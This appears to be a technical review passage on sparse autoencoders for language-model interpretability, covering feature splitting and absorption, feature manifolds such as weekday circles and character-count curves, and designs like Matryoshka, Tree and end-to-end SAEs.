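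This answers part of Mendel's challenge, since clusters and ordered circles can follow from co-occurrence and limited space. It could also explain Li and colleagues' lobes. However, the autoencoder only has to reconstruct which words were in its input. A language model also computes with its features, and they may be arranged in ways that make that computation easier.

### Separating the network, the data and the objective

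Li and colleagues' controls cannot show whether a pattern comes from the network, the text or the SAE. Random directions and shuffled labels lack any structure, so a pattern from any of the three sources will score higher than they do. To identify the source, an experiment has to change one of the three and hold the others fixed.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared SAEs trained with different objectives on the same layer of GPT-2 small. The standard SAE was trained to reconstruct the layer's activations, and the alternative was trained to preserve the network's output. The average cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.166 higher in the standard SAE. The difference was only 0.04 when the alternative SAE also had to preserve the activations of later layers.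 This second comparison is more informative, because an SAE trained on the output alone can send information through the later layers by a route that the original network does not use. Differences in the number of active latents did not explain the gap.

Some clustering therefore comes from the goal of reconstructing activations. The experiment probably does not measure the objective's full contribution, because all the SAEs had an L1 penalty, which itself favours splitting.

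Dorrell shows that if each latent represents exactly one feature, and no feature's strength can be calculated from the others, the latents' directions approach those of the network's features as λ approaches zero. The angles between latents then approach the angles between features. With a larger λ, correlated features mix slightly. These conditions don't hold under absorption or splitting, so anyone interpreting an angle has to check first that neither latent has absorbed part of another feature.

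Testing whether an arrangement comes from the data or from the network's computation requires a task in which the data cannot supply it. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the direction of one American city from another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no pair was more frequent than any other. The network nevertheless arranged the 1,000 cities as a map, and a linear probe fitted to some of them predicted the coordinates of the rest with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

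The researchers then tested whether the network used the map to do the task, and found that it did. When they kept only the directions that encode the coordinates and replaced everything else with its average, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed just those directions, accuracy fell to 22%, about what guessing among four quadrants would achieve.

Prieto and colleagues suggest comparing the shape that feature directions form with the co-activation of those features. If the angles follow co-activation, as they do for months in the word autoencoder, the data could have produced the shape. If the shape appears without that correlation, as it does for the cities, the computation is the more likely cause. In a language model, an arrangement that follows co-activation will often also suit the computation. January and February are neighbours in text and in the calendar, and a model that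 learned their arrangement from the text could still use it to work out which month comes next. Co-activation can show where an arrangement might have come from, but not whether later layers depend on it.

Mendel's imaginary copy suggests a more direct test for clusters in language models. A researcher could change the angles between related latents, keep every latent's activation strength the same, and retrain the next layer to read the new directions. If the retrained layer easily recovered its original performance, the old angles would have mattered little for the computation.

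## Features that lie on curves and surfaces

Dates, temperatures and character counts take many neighbouring values. If a network represents such a property along a curve or surface, called a feature manifold, an SAE has to describe it with separate fixed directions. The number of latents the SAE uses then depends on its settings as well as on the network.

### Covering a circle with latents

Suppose that activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. A dictionary has K latents with evenly spaced directions, and only one latent may be active at a time. The nearest latent is then at most an angle of π/K away. If the angle between it and the activation is φ, the best strength is cos φ and the squared error is sin² φ. The average over the whole circle is

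½ − sin(2π/K) / (4π/K) ≈ π² / (3K²)

The error is about 5.0% for K = 8 and 1.3% for K = 16. Each doubling of K cuts the error roughly fourfold, but it never reaches zero.

If two latents can be active at once, three directions spaced 120 degrees apart can reconstruct the circle exactly, because every point on it is a nonnegative combination of the two directions on either side. Adding more latents still lowers the L1 penalty, because closer directions need less total activation. With K evenly spaced latents, two neighbouring latents active and no reconstruction error, the mean L1 is tan(π/K) / (π/K).

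| Latents (K) | Error with one active | Mean L1 with two active and no error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 5.0% | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.3% | 1.01 |
| 32 | 0.3% | 1.003 |

Further splitting always brings some gain. This agrees with Dorrell's result that splitting stops only when every ray of data has its own latent, since a circle has infinitely many rays. The gains soon become tiny, though, and a one-step encoder can only approximate the ideal strengths on which the last column is based.

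Trained SAEs behave similarly. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. As they added latents, each one covered a shorter arc, a pattern they call tiling. The loss fell slightly with each addition and levelled off only after dozens of latents.

### Circles for days and months

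In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that language models use such features. To distinguish a true two-dimensional feature from two ordinary ones, they defined a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift separates it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and dog breeds exclude one another, so both examples reduce to simpler features. A circular feature is not reducible, because its two coordinates depend on each other and are usually both active.

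To find candidates, the researchers grouped SAE latents by cosine similarity and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. They expected the sparsity penalty to produce a cluster of many latents in each circle's plane, instead of just two. They found circles for days, months and twentieth-century years in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday, and similar questions about months. Both models answered about 60% of the day questions correctly. Mistral answered 87% of the month questions correctly, and Llama answered 99%. In early layers, the researchers moved the activation for the named day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. This changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation for the other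 day. Two dimensions therefore carried most of the information about the day that the later layers used.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle of months. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into a plain addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never gave a month. At the final token, the answer began to form at layer 18, but a circle of months appeared only at layers 22 to 25.

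It is also uncertain whether the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early" and "very late" moved a day's activation towards the previous or next day, as expected if positions between days stood for times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far.

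Gupta and colleagues also tested whether positions between days affect the model's predictions about time. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length along an "early–late" direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. In web text, the activations formed seven separate clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift that each context gives to all seven days.

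*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reported that movement along the fitted circle changes the output smoothly. Gupta and colleagues attribute this smoothness to intervening close to the output. When they intervened at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. If the model has only seven weekday states, an SAE with seven weekday latents has not split a continuous property, although a plain list of those latents would still omit their order. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are already discrete, so properties such as colour may behave differently.

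### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The number of characters in a line is a better test, with up to 150 values in one experiment. Text wrapped to a fixed width breaks wherever the next word would not fit, so a model that predicts the breaks must track the line's length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) rewrapped prose to widths of 15 to 150 characters and gave it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

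The average activations for each of the 150 character counts followed a twisting curve, with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. A linear probe predicted the count from an early layer with an R² of 0.985, but this accuracy does not show that the count has a single direction.

In the researchers' dictionary of 10 million latents, trained on several layers of the model at once, ten latents tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65, and the ranges became wider at higher counts. For most counts, two latents were active at once, much as in the last column of the circle table. Together, the ten latents reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

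Removing the six-dimensional subspace increased the model's loss mainly where the next token was a line break. Moving the activation within that subspace to the average position for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. The model therefore uses the curve to decide when to break lines.

The model also has a curve for the width of earlier lines. Certain attention heads, which copy information between tokens according to how well the tokens match, compare this curve with the count curve. The weights of one such head rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the match strongest when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. This would not work if the count and the width were each stored as a single number, because their product grows with both. Several heads use different offsets, and their outputs add up to a finer estimate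 of the space left.

One could also describe this rotation as a set of connections between every count latent and every width latent. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of understanding such a description a "complexity tax". But they needed the latents to find the curves. Their first attempts with probes failed because they did not know which quantities to look for or at which tokens.

The pattern does not hold for every ordered property. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied bracket depth, indentation, table position and numeric magnitude in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. They found one-dimensional curves covered by local latents when the model could compute the value from the token itself. When the model had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representation had more dimensions or no coherent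 shape.

### Why a network might use a curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair. For example, years form a line and dates of the year form a loop. Its first assumption is that each value has its own direction, which changes continuously with the value. The representation can then stretch or bend the original shape but cannot cut it or join its ends. A loop therefore stays a loop, and seven separate values, such as the days of the week, would become seven separate points.

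The second assumption concerns nearby values. If two values are a small distance d apart, the cosine similarity between their directions is g(d²), where g is a smooth function that equals 1 at zero and initially decreases. Two vectors of length one with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. A small change d in the feature therefore moves its representation by about

√(−2g′(0)) × d

The factor is the same at every point, so distances along the curve are proportional to distances in the feature.

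A curve is also more useful than a straight line to later layers, which take weighted sums of activations. If the decades lie on a curve that bends through enough dimensions, a weighted sum can be higher for the 1940s than for both the 1930s and the 1950s. This is impossible on a straight line, where any weighted sum changes steadily with the value. Gurnee and colleagues add that placing 150 counts on a straight line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid this but waste space, and a curve in six dimensions is a compromise.

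Modell and colleagues checked the theory on years in GPT-2 small and on colours and dates in OpenAI text embeddings. The years were in almost perfect order along their curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Their spacing matched differences in log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99, rather than the number of years between them, so recent years were further apart. The researchers chose this scale, based on GPT-2's release in 2019, after the simpler one failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it. Dates also fitted the theory well, with a correlation of 0.97, while colours fitted less clearly.

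The theory describes what follows if a network represents a feature continuously, but researchers still have to test whether it does so for each feature. Modell and colleagues conjecture that sparsity makes SAE latents trace these curves, and that this causes much of the splitting seen in SAEs.

### Competition between common manifolds and rare features

Tiling could do more harm in a large dictionary if it used up latents that would otherwise represent rare features. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a decision about how many latents to give each feature. They assume that every latent serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, which excludes absorption. If feature i occurs on a share pᵢ of inputs and has a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ) with nᵢ latents, the SAE minimises

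Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N

A discrete feature is either present or absent, so one latent is enough to represent it. If every feature were discrete, a dictionary of N latents would represent the N most common ones. But a feature that lies on a manifold can be represented more accurately with many latents.

Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to 1/n^β. The n-th latent on a common manifold then reduces the loss in proportion to 1/n^(1+β). Giving a first latent to the n-th most common discrete feature reduces it in proportion to 1/n^(1+α). If β is less than α, the benefit of tiling falls more slowly, and the manifold takes a growing share of the dictionary. The number of features with any latents at all grows only as

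N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about five times as many features. When β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to dictionary size. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which the most common feature was a manifold with a much smaller β and all the others were discrete. About 97 million of the 100 million latents went to the manifold, leaving about 3 million for the other features.

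Simple curves are unlikely to cause this problem. The reconstruction error on the circle falls fourfold each time the number of latents, K, doubles, so β is 2. On a surface with D dimensions, the width of each latent's patch shrinks as 1/K^(1/D), so β for the error is 2/D, which is below 0.5 only when D is greater than 4. In SAEs trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the total loss, which includes the sparsity penalty, fell even more slowly, with a β of about 0.05. Some of those spheres could each take up at least 10,000 latents.

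Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime, partly because nobody knows α. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, latent frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 on logarithmic axes. They take this to suggest that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. In their formula, however, the slope is −(1+α), so the measured slopes would make α negative and rule out the harmful regime. Latent frequencies are an unreliable guide to feature frequencies in any case, because absorption and tiling both change how often latents fire.

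A better reason to expect little tiling is that real features vary in strength. When the researchers let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as closer to cones because of this variation.

The encoder probably explains the change, because a latent with a fixed threshold cannot cover the same arc at every radius. For example, a latent that activates when the dot product of the activation with its direction exceeds 0.9 covers 26 degrees on either side of its direction at radius 1 and 63 degrees at radius 2, but never activates at radius 0.5. A TopK SAE could avoid this difficulty by choosing the latents with the highest dot products, but Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

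Heavy tiling should also leave many latents with nearly identical directions. On a circle, about 26 latents would bring the cosine similarity between neighbours above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in Gemma Scope SAEs. In the one dictionary they examined closely, whenever an active latent had a neighbour this similar, that neighbour was never active. This makes heavily tiled curves unlikely in that dictionary, but higher-dimensional surfaces could hold thousands of latents at lower similarities.

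Gurnee and colleagues checked directly for heavy tiling on the character-count curve. Dictionaries of different sizes covered the curve with latents that had very similar ranges, so the larger dictionaries had not simply cut it into smaller pieces.

### SAEs on known manifolds

The April 2026 paper *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* tests how trained SAEs divide up a manifold and distinguishes three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold and reconstructs every point on it. In shattering, each latent covers a separate region. In dilution, many latents overlap and no small group is enough to reconstruct the whole manifold.

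The researchers first made artificial data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. Each input was a sum of points from a few of these manifolds. TopK SAEs with 512 latents came closest to capturing the manifolds when about 4 latents were active per input (an L0 of about 4). They shattered the manifolds at lower L0 and diluted them at higher L0.

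The main experiment used layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and five SAE designs, with about 32,000 or 65,000 latents. The researchers collected activations for nine properties, including temperature, age, colour, year and political bias. For several of these, moving an activation along the curve changed the output as expected. On prompts about the weather, for example, the most likely word shifted gradually from cold words to hot ones.

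None of the SAE designs achieved compact capture. The researchers added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which indicates dilution. Individual latents still had preferred regions. Some latents for years responded to the final digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

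These results make it harder to find manifolds by clustering latents by direction, because latents that together span a subspace can be perpendicular, and latents on distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. The researchers instead fitted an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, to estimate which latents tend to activate together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. Either relationship can indicate that latents share a manifold.

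This method clearly separated the groups for colours, days and temperature, as did a simpler measure of co-activation, but cosine similarity between directions did not. The test was small, with only three latents per property. When applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and also found one related to measurement error in scientific text. The researchers nevertheless describe it as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

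The paper also attributes the disagreement between dictionaries to different SAEs dividing the same manifold in different places. The directions of individual latents matched poorly across SAE designs, but when the researchers compared activation patterns on a single manifold, the designs agreed strongly.

### Splitting a curve and splitting a hierarchy

Curves and hierarchies both split because activating one well-placed latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating two. In a hierarchy, splitting "dog" into breeds can end when every breed has a latent, but the dictionary loses the general category. Splitting a curve has no natural stopping point, and a list of the resulting latents omits their order and the distances between them.

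Points between latents represent intermediate values on a curve, but not between separate categories. When Haiku's latents for 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters are both active, their relative strengths indicate a count in between, whereas a mixture of the latents for commas and question marks does not indicate a third punctuation mark. Co-activation alone cannot always distinguish curves from categories, because the latents of a shattered curve exclude each other, just as those of categories do. A stronger test, which Gupta and colleagues used on weekdays, is to move an early activation between two latents and check whether the model treats the points in between as intermediate values.

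Both kinds of splitting can affect the same latents. Three of Haiku's latents covered character counts from roughly 20 to 45. One was active at every line width, another was more active on wide lines, and the third was more active close to the end of the line. Splitting along the curve accounts for their shared range, and splitting by a second property accounts for the differences among them.

Allowing more latents to be active can help with both hierarchies and curves. In a hierarchy, a general latent can then be active alongside the specific one. On a curve, a few directions can replace many local latents, although too high an L0 leads to dilution. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports that dictionary units with several dimensions also split manifolds, though less often than SAE latents and almost always into exactly two parts.

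The attention head that compares the character count with the line width applies the same rotation to the whole character-count curve. This is direct evidence that separate latents need not mean separate rules. A diagram with ten count latents would show many connections for this one operation.

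## Dictionaries trained to split less

The usual SAE loss favours splitting whether or not the network has a general feature, so several groups have changed the loss or the encoder. Some designs are meant to keep general latents in the dictionary. Others let latents split but record which ones belong together.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries at once. The smallest contains only the first few latents, and each larger one adds more latents to those of the one before. Every dictionary in the series must reconstruct the activation on its own. Bussmann and colleagues minimise

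Σ ‖x − (D₁…ₘ f₁…ₘ + c)‖²

where the sum covers the chosen sizes m, and each term uses only the first m latents. One encoder computes all the strengths, a BatchTopK rule sets L0, and a small extra term revives latents that have stopped activating. An ordinary SAE is the special case with a single size.

The earlier example with three equally common breeds shows the effect. Suppose the inner dictionary has one latent and the full dictionary has four. The table compares three ways to use them.

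| Inner latent | Other latents | Active on each dog | Inner error | Full error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Labrador", including the dog direction | "Poodle" and "terrier", likewise; one unused | 1 | 4/3 | 0 |
| "Dog" | The three breed directions | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "Dog" plus a third of each breed | Three adjusted breed latents | 2 | 2/3 | 0 |

An ordinary sparsity penalty favours the arrangement in the top row, where only one latent activates per dog. In a Matryoshka SAE, that arrangement has the highest inner-dictionary error of the three rows, because the inner dictionary has no latent for poodles or terriers. A general latent that activates on every dog reduces the inner error, and the breed latents cannot replace it because the inner dictionary does not include them.

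Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using five nested sizes starting at 2,048. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed an average of one latent per letter instead of three. In a separate model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE's latent for female words did not fire on "Lily" because another latent had absorbed that name. A Matryoshka SAE had a "Lily" latent, but its latent for female names still fired on "Lily".

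The improvement extended to tasks that do not involve spelling. On 35 classification tasks, including professions, sentiment and programming languages, the best single latent in a Matryoshka SAE did better than the best one in a BatchTopK SAE at every L0. Matryoshka SAEs also did considerably better than six other designs at removing a chosen concept. In one test of this, a classifier learns to recognise professions from data where profession and gender always go together. The researchers ablate the latents for gender and check whether the classifier becomes more accurate at recognising professions. In another, they ablate the latents for one class and check whether classifiers for other classes still work.

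At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE reconstructed the activations slightly less well than the BatchTopK SAE, explaining 70% of the variance compared with 72%. At higher L0, the two preserved the language model's predictions about equally well. Training the Matryoshka SAE with five nested sizes took about 50% longer.

Matryoshka SAEs did not show this advantage everywhere. On small models trained only on board games, where researchers know many of the relevant features, they recovered those features no better than other designs, and did somewhat worse at high L0. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B and found that the latents scored lower on automated interpretability than those of ordinary TopK SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues had found no clear difference from BatchTopK SAEs, but Peter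 and Søgaard used a tenth as much training data and a much earlier layer, so the studies do not directly contradict each other. Within a Matryoshka SAE, the average correlation between predicted and actual activation strengths was 0.74 for the innermost latents and 0.57 for the outermost.

### Mixed features in the inner dictionary

The bottom row of the breed table has the lowest Matryoshka loss, but its latents are not the network's features. The inner latent hedges by including a third of every breed. The labrador latent must then remove the poodle and terrier directions that the inner latent has added, so it points along

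2l − p − t

where l, p and t are the three breed directions. Any two of these adjusted breed latents have a cosine similarity of −½. The network's breed directions are perpendicular, and the split latents of an ordinary SAE have a cosine of +½. In this example, nesting therefore preserves the general latent but replaces one distortion of the breed latents with another.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, found the same pattern in trained SAEs. Their artificial data had 11 general concepts, three of which had three specific concepts each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the general concepts. A Matryoshka SAE kept them, but its directions for specific concepts under the same parent had negative similarities to one another, unlike the true directions.

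The Gemma experiments would probably have missed this hedging. Bussmann and colleagues measured shared information between latents by averaging each latent's highest cosine similarity to any other. Matryoshka SAEs scored much lower than ordinary ones, but negative similarities do not raise that average. A meta-SAE trained on the latents' directions also explained less variance for the Matryoshka SAE than for the ordinary one (42% compared with 55%). These results are good evidence that Matryoshka latents share fewer positive components, but they do not show that hedging is absent.

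Giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss should reduce hedging, but it also weakens the protection against absorption. When Bussmann and colleagues weighted each reconstruction by the number of latents it added, the SAE preserved the language model's predictions as well as a BatchTopK SAE did, but absorption increased and the SAE became worse at removing unwanted concepts. Absorption was also higher with three nested sizes instead of five, and slightly lower with ten, though using ten made interpretability and the language model's predictions worse.

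Nesting may also fail to protect general latents for rare categories. The inner dictionaries have room only for latents that greatly reduce reconstruction error, usually common ones. If a rare category and its subcategories all have latents in the outermost group, the loss does not stop the specific latents from absorbing the general one. For example, a general latent for deception would be protected only if deception were common or prominent enough in the training text for the latent to be in an inner dictionary.

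### Choosing a dictionary by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, had earlier proposed replacing sparsity with a different measure of simplicity. Imagine sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each activation, the message must identify the active latents and give their strengths. This takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ m) bits

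where B is the number of bits for each strength and m is the dictionary size. A larger dictionary can reduce L0, but each active latent then takes more bits to identify.

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, the message is about 1,405 bits long. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens has an L0 of 1, but identifying that latent takes about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993 bits because it multiplies the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.) Description length therefore penalises the memorising dictionary that sparsity alone would favour.

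The clearest example involves two yes-or-no features, A and B. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents that are never active together, for "A without B", "B without A" and "both". If A and B occur with frequencies p_A and p_B, and occur together with frequency p_AB, splitting lowers the average L0 from p_A + p_B to p_A + p_B − p_AB. The description therefore becomes sparser whenever A and B sometimes occur together.

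The number of bits can go either way. Stating whether a latent with frequency p is active takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, and the total adds this up over the latents. The table shows the result when A and B each occur on 10% of inputs.

| Inputs with both features | L0: two latents | L0: three latents | Bits: two latents | Bits: three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
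| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Splitting shortens the description only if the features occur together on more than about 2.5% of inputs. Minimizing description length would thus keep an SAE from learning a "blue square" latent if blueness and squareness were nearly independent.

Minimizing description length does not protect general categories in the same way. Suppose that dogs occur on 1% of inputs and that 30% of them are labradors. Separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" take about 0.110 bits per input, while the absorbed pair, "labrador" and "any other dog", takes 0.090. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a different code for hierarchies, which specifies whether the dog is a labrador only when a dog is present. This code is always shorter than the one for the absorbed pair, but for features this rare the saving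 is only about 0.03%, so description length barely favors keeping the hierarchy over absorbing it.

Ayonrinde and colleagues used the measure to choose among trained SAEs, not as a training loss. Their only experiment was on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Among SAEs with equal reconstruction error, the widest and sparsest had latents that resembled whole digits, and the narrowest had latents for small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. The result is encouraging, but strokes are reusable parts, so the experiment does not test what happens to a general category and its members.

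### Choosing latents one at a time

The encoder of an ordinary SAE calculates every latent's strength from the activation in one step. Costa and colleagues replaced it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing that selects latents in sequence:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Find the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the remainder.
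3. Subtract that latent's contribution and repeat with what is left.

After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the latent just chosen. The design therefore suits hierarchies in which general and specific concepts have perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level may overlap. Costa and colleagues call this structure conditional orthogonality. On their artificial data with this structure, the matching pursuit SAE was the only one to recover both the hierarchy and the similarities within each level. It began to fail when concepts at the same level were very similar.

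The researchers also tested four vision models, including CLIP, which represents images and captions in the same space. At a given L0, matching pursuit reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs. On CLIP, ordinary SAEs mostly learned separate latents for images and text, while matching pursuit learned many that responded to both. Matching pursuit's reconstruction also never gets worse when the user allows more latents, because each step can only shrink the remainder. A TopK SAE's reconstruction often gets worse if the user changes k after training.

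But the algorithm does not itself discourage absorption. Suppose a labrador activation is d + l, and the dictionary has a dog latent d and a merged labrador latent (d + l)/√2. The labrador latent has the largest dot product, and subtracting its contribution leaves nothing, so the encoder never selects the dog latent. If the number of steps is limited, merging frees a step for something else, just as it frees a place in a TopK SAE.

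This may explain why the results on artificial data did not carry over to a language model. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, each with about 24,000 latents. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction, but it did significantly worse than an ordinary TopK SAE on absorption and splitting, and its latents were harder to interpret. Costa and colleagues had warned that the method might suit other kinds of structure poorly, and presented it as a way to test an assumption about representations, not as a generally better SAE. Bricken and colleagues' concern about encoders with a stronger search applies here too.

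### Building a tree into the dictionary

Matryoshka training orders latents from general to specific, but does not record which general latent is the parent of each specific one. Researchers usually infer this afterwards by looking for pairs in which the general latent is active on nearly every input that activates the specific one. Cao and colleagues show that this test can link unrelated latents. One latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" seemed to have a child that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was also active on those words, though only weakly. A latent active on 20% of tokens is worse, because it can appear to be the parent of many unrelated latents.

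They therefore also require that the directions of both parent and child help to reconstruct the child's concept. To test a pair, they train a linear probe to detect when the child is active and compare both latents' directions with the probe's. The political latent fails this test as a child of the time latent, while latents for more specific time words pass.

Their Tree SAE builds both requirements into training. It divides the latents into two or four levels and assigns each latent either to a parent at an earlier level or to a root that is always on. The strength of a child is

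f*_child = f_child if f*_parent > 0, and 0 otherwise

so a labrador latent assigned to "dog" cannot activate while the dog latent is off. This rule alone would allow the dog latent to activate weakly while the labrador latent carried the dog direction. To prevent that, the loss adds up the reconstruction error after each level, much as a Matryoshka loss does, so that the parent must be useful without its children. During training, the SAE also moves children that have stopped activating to parents with more reconstruction error left to explain.

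On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting with about 24,000 or 49,000 latents, and did better with 6,000. They also reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. A larger share of their parent–child pairs met both requirements, though this comparison favours Tree SAEs because their training promotes the properties being tested. Some pairs still failed, and the tree left more latents permanently inactive than other designs. The tree also does not rule out absorption completely, since a labrador latent attached directly to the root can still absorb the dog feature.

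Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, use a tree for a different purpose. They treat splitting as evidence of a hierarchy in the network and try to turn it into an index. Their hierarchical SAE consists of four complete SAEs, with 2,048 to 16,384 latents, trained together on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. Each latent in a larger SAE can have one parent in the next smaller SAE, and the loss includes a small penalty

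‖parent's output − sum of its children's outputs‖²

During training, the method sometimes replaces a parent's output with its children's output, which also pushes the two outputs to agree. Every 5,000 steps, it reassigns latents to the most similar parents, leaving out the 20% with the weakest matches.

Children in a Tree SAE add detail to their parent's output, whereas here they replace it. Suppose the parent writes d on a labrador. A child that writes only l has a squared mismatch of 2 with the parent's output, and a child that writes d + l has one of 1. The penalty therefore favours breed latents that contain the dog direction, which is the usual result of splitting. The general latent remains only because a smaller SAE still has it.

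In one of the resulting trees, a latent for science, technology and research leads to one for scientific disciplines, which branches into one for the words "science" and "scientists" and another for names such as "biology" and "physics". Luo and colleagues report that these links are more coherent than links drawn afterwards between separately trained SAEs, and that reconstruction and interpretability are at least as good as in standard SAEs. Someone who looks up "punctuation" in such an index could find both the general latent and its parts. But the links only describe how the four SAEs relate to one another, not whether the network applies one rule to punctuation or a separate rule to each mark.

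### Training on the network's output

End-to-end SAEs, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024, address that question more directly. The SAE's output replaces the original activation, the rest of the network runs as usual, and the loss compares the resulting predictions with the original ones:

KL(ŷ, y) + φ S(f)

Here y and ŷ are the next-token probabilities before and after the replacement, KL measures the difference between them, and φ is the weight on an L1 penalty. Training no longer rewards the SAE for representing details of the activation that do not affect the output.

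At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs that caused similar damage to the network's predictions.

| Training objective | L0 | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69 | 26,000 |
| Preserve the output | 28 | 22,000 |
| Preserve the output and later activations | 37 | 15,000 |

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. The version trained only on the output produced quite different latents from one random seed to another, while the version that also preserved later activations produced consistent latents. The tests covered only GPT-2 small and a model with one million parameters.

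The smaller number of latents suggests that some splitting in standard SAEs follows distinctions that matter little to the network's predictions. Directions were also closer to perpendicular in the end-to-end SAEs, but this evidence is less clear. Within each type of SAE, dictionaries with fewer latents in use tended to have more similar directions, whereas we would expect less similar ones if similarity simply measured splitting.

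End-to-end training also does not remove the cause of absorption. The separate and merged dictionaries for dogs and labradors both reproduce the activation, and therefore the output, exactly, but the merged one has the smaller L1 penalty. Braun and colleagues did not test for absorption, but the sparsity argument gives no reason to expect end-to-end training to reduce it much.

### What the designs assume about concepts

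Among these methods, Matryoshka and Tree SAEs have the best evidence of reducing splitting in language models. Each relies on a different assumption about how concepts are arranged.

| Design | Effect on splitting | Assumption | Largest language model in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Reduces it; keeps common general latents | General concepts do most to reduce reconstruction error | Gemma-2-2B |
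| Tree SAE | Reduces it within the tree | Each concept has at most one parent | GPT-2 small |
| Hierarchical SAE | Organises it | A general concept equals the sum of its special cases | Gemma-2-2B |
| Matching pursuit SAE | Made it worse in GPT-2 | General and specific directions are perpendicular | GPT-2 small |
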